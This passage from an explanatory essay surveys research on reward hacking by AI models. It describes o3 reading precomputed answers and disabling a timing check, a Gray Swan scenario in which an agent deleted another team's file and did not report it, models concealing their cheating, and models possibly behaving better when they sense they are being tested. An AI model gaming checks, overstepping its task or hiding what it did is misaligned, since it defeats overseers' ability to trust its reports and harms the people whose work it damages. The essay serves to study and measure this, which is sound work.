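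The abstract for Dragan's ICML keynote in July 2025 puts more emphasis on continuity. It traces one question, what the "losses/rewards/metrics ought to be in the first place", from the robot arm of her PhD through self-driving cars to Gemini. This is compatible with the change she described in 2024, because the question of what to optimise stayed the same even though common sense was no longer what the machine lacked.

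### A model that admitted its plan was wrong

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports part of this account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 software and AI research tasks, one of which was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing its own. The program also disabled a function the scoring software needed to time it accurately, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

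METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. The boat-racing agent could not have answered this question, because it had no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user had intended.

Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when METR asked it to solve the task in the intended way, or asked it not to cheat. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR acknowledges that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

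The choice of task mattered far more. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests several possible reasons, including that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that o3 could read the whole scoring function on them.

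### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models to find out whether training causes this behaviour. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and coding problems with answers that software could check. Developers had also used reward models to train some of the models on a broader set of tasks, and they had trained the second model in one pair on preference comparisons. The study therefore doesn't completely isolate reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

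The researchers tested all the models in eight settings that could be gamed. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the scoring program checked little more than whether every answer was present and in the right format. A model gamed this test if it made up a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

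The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the large share of coding problems in training.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models struggled in the more complicated settings and sometimes didn't get far enough to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether training rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

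More reasoning during the test had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at or near their highest rates with no reasoning. Permission to skip an impossible task reduced gaming more in some settings than in others. In the test with the empty file, it brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

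### The model that cheated least

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of much newer models. The reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

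| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Greater capability does not always lead to more gaming. GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, had the lowest rate, and newer models had lower rates than older ones from the same company, as with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who kept the reward fixed while they strengthened the agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their models with different rewards, and may well have improved those rewards as the models became more capable.

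Training is the most natural explanation for the gap. As METR points out, models receive no reward for their scores on tests like these, so cheating is probably a habit left over from training. Developers can weaken it by repairing faulty scoring programs, penalising exploits or giving more weight to users' instructions. The seven best-ranked models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the companies' methods matter. But models from the same company have much in common, and the rates alone don't show which part of the training was responsible.

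Test design clearly affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Its own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Excluding those runs lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Telling models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating would count as failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

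Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so different tests can't explain the gap. It also keeps the scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The scenarios could still suit some models by chance. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, so changing a few scenarios might change the order at the top. The uncertainty at the top is considerable, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. On another test, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra took forbidden actions more often than its predecessors.

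Concealment is harder to rule out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and most would not admit it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used deception. METR had warned in 2025 that penalising only detected cheating also rewards cheating that is harder to detect, and recommended that developers repair the scoring program instead.

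If two models each cheat in 8% of runs, but a test detects every case from one and only a tenth of the cases from the other, it records rates of 8% and 0.8%. Concealment could therefore change the order of the best models, but it is much less likely to explain the whole gap. For Astra to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the test would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheating.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned this possibility, but a model could act on it without mentioning it. Developers could investigate by testing a model before and after each stage of training, on loopholes it had never met, with and without signs that someone was watching. An outside tester with access only to the finished model can try new loopholes and vary the signs of observation, but can't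 find out which stage of training changed the model's behaviour.
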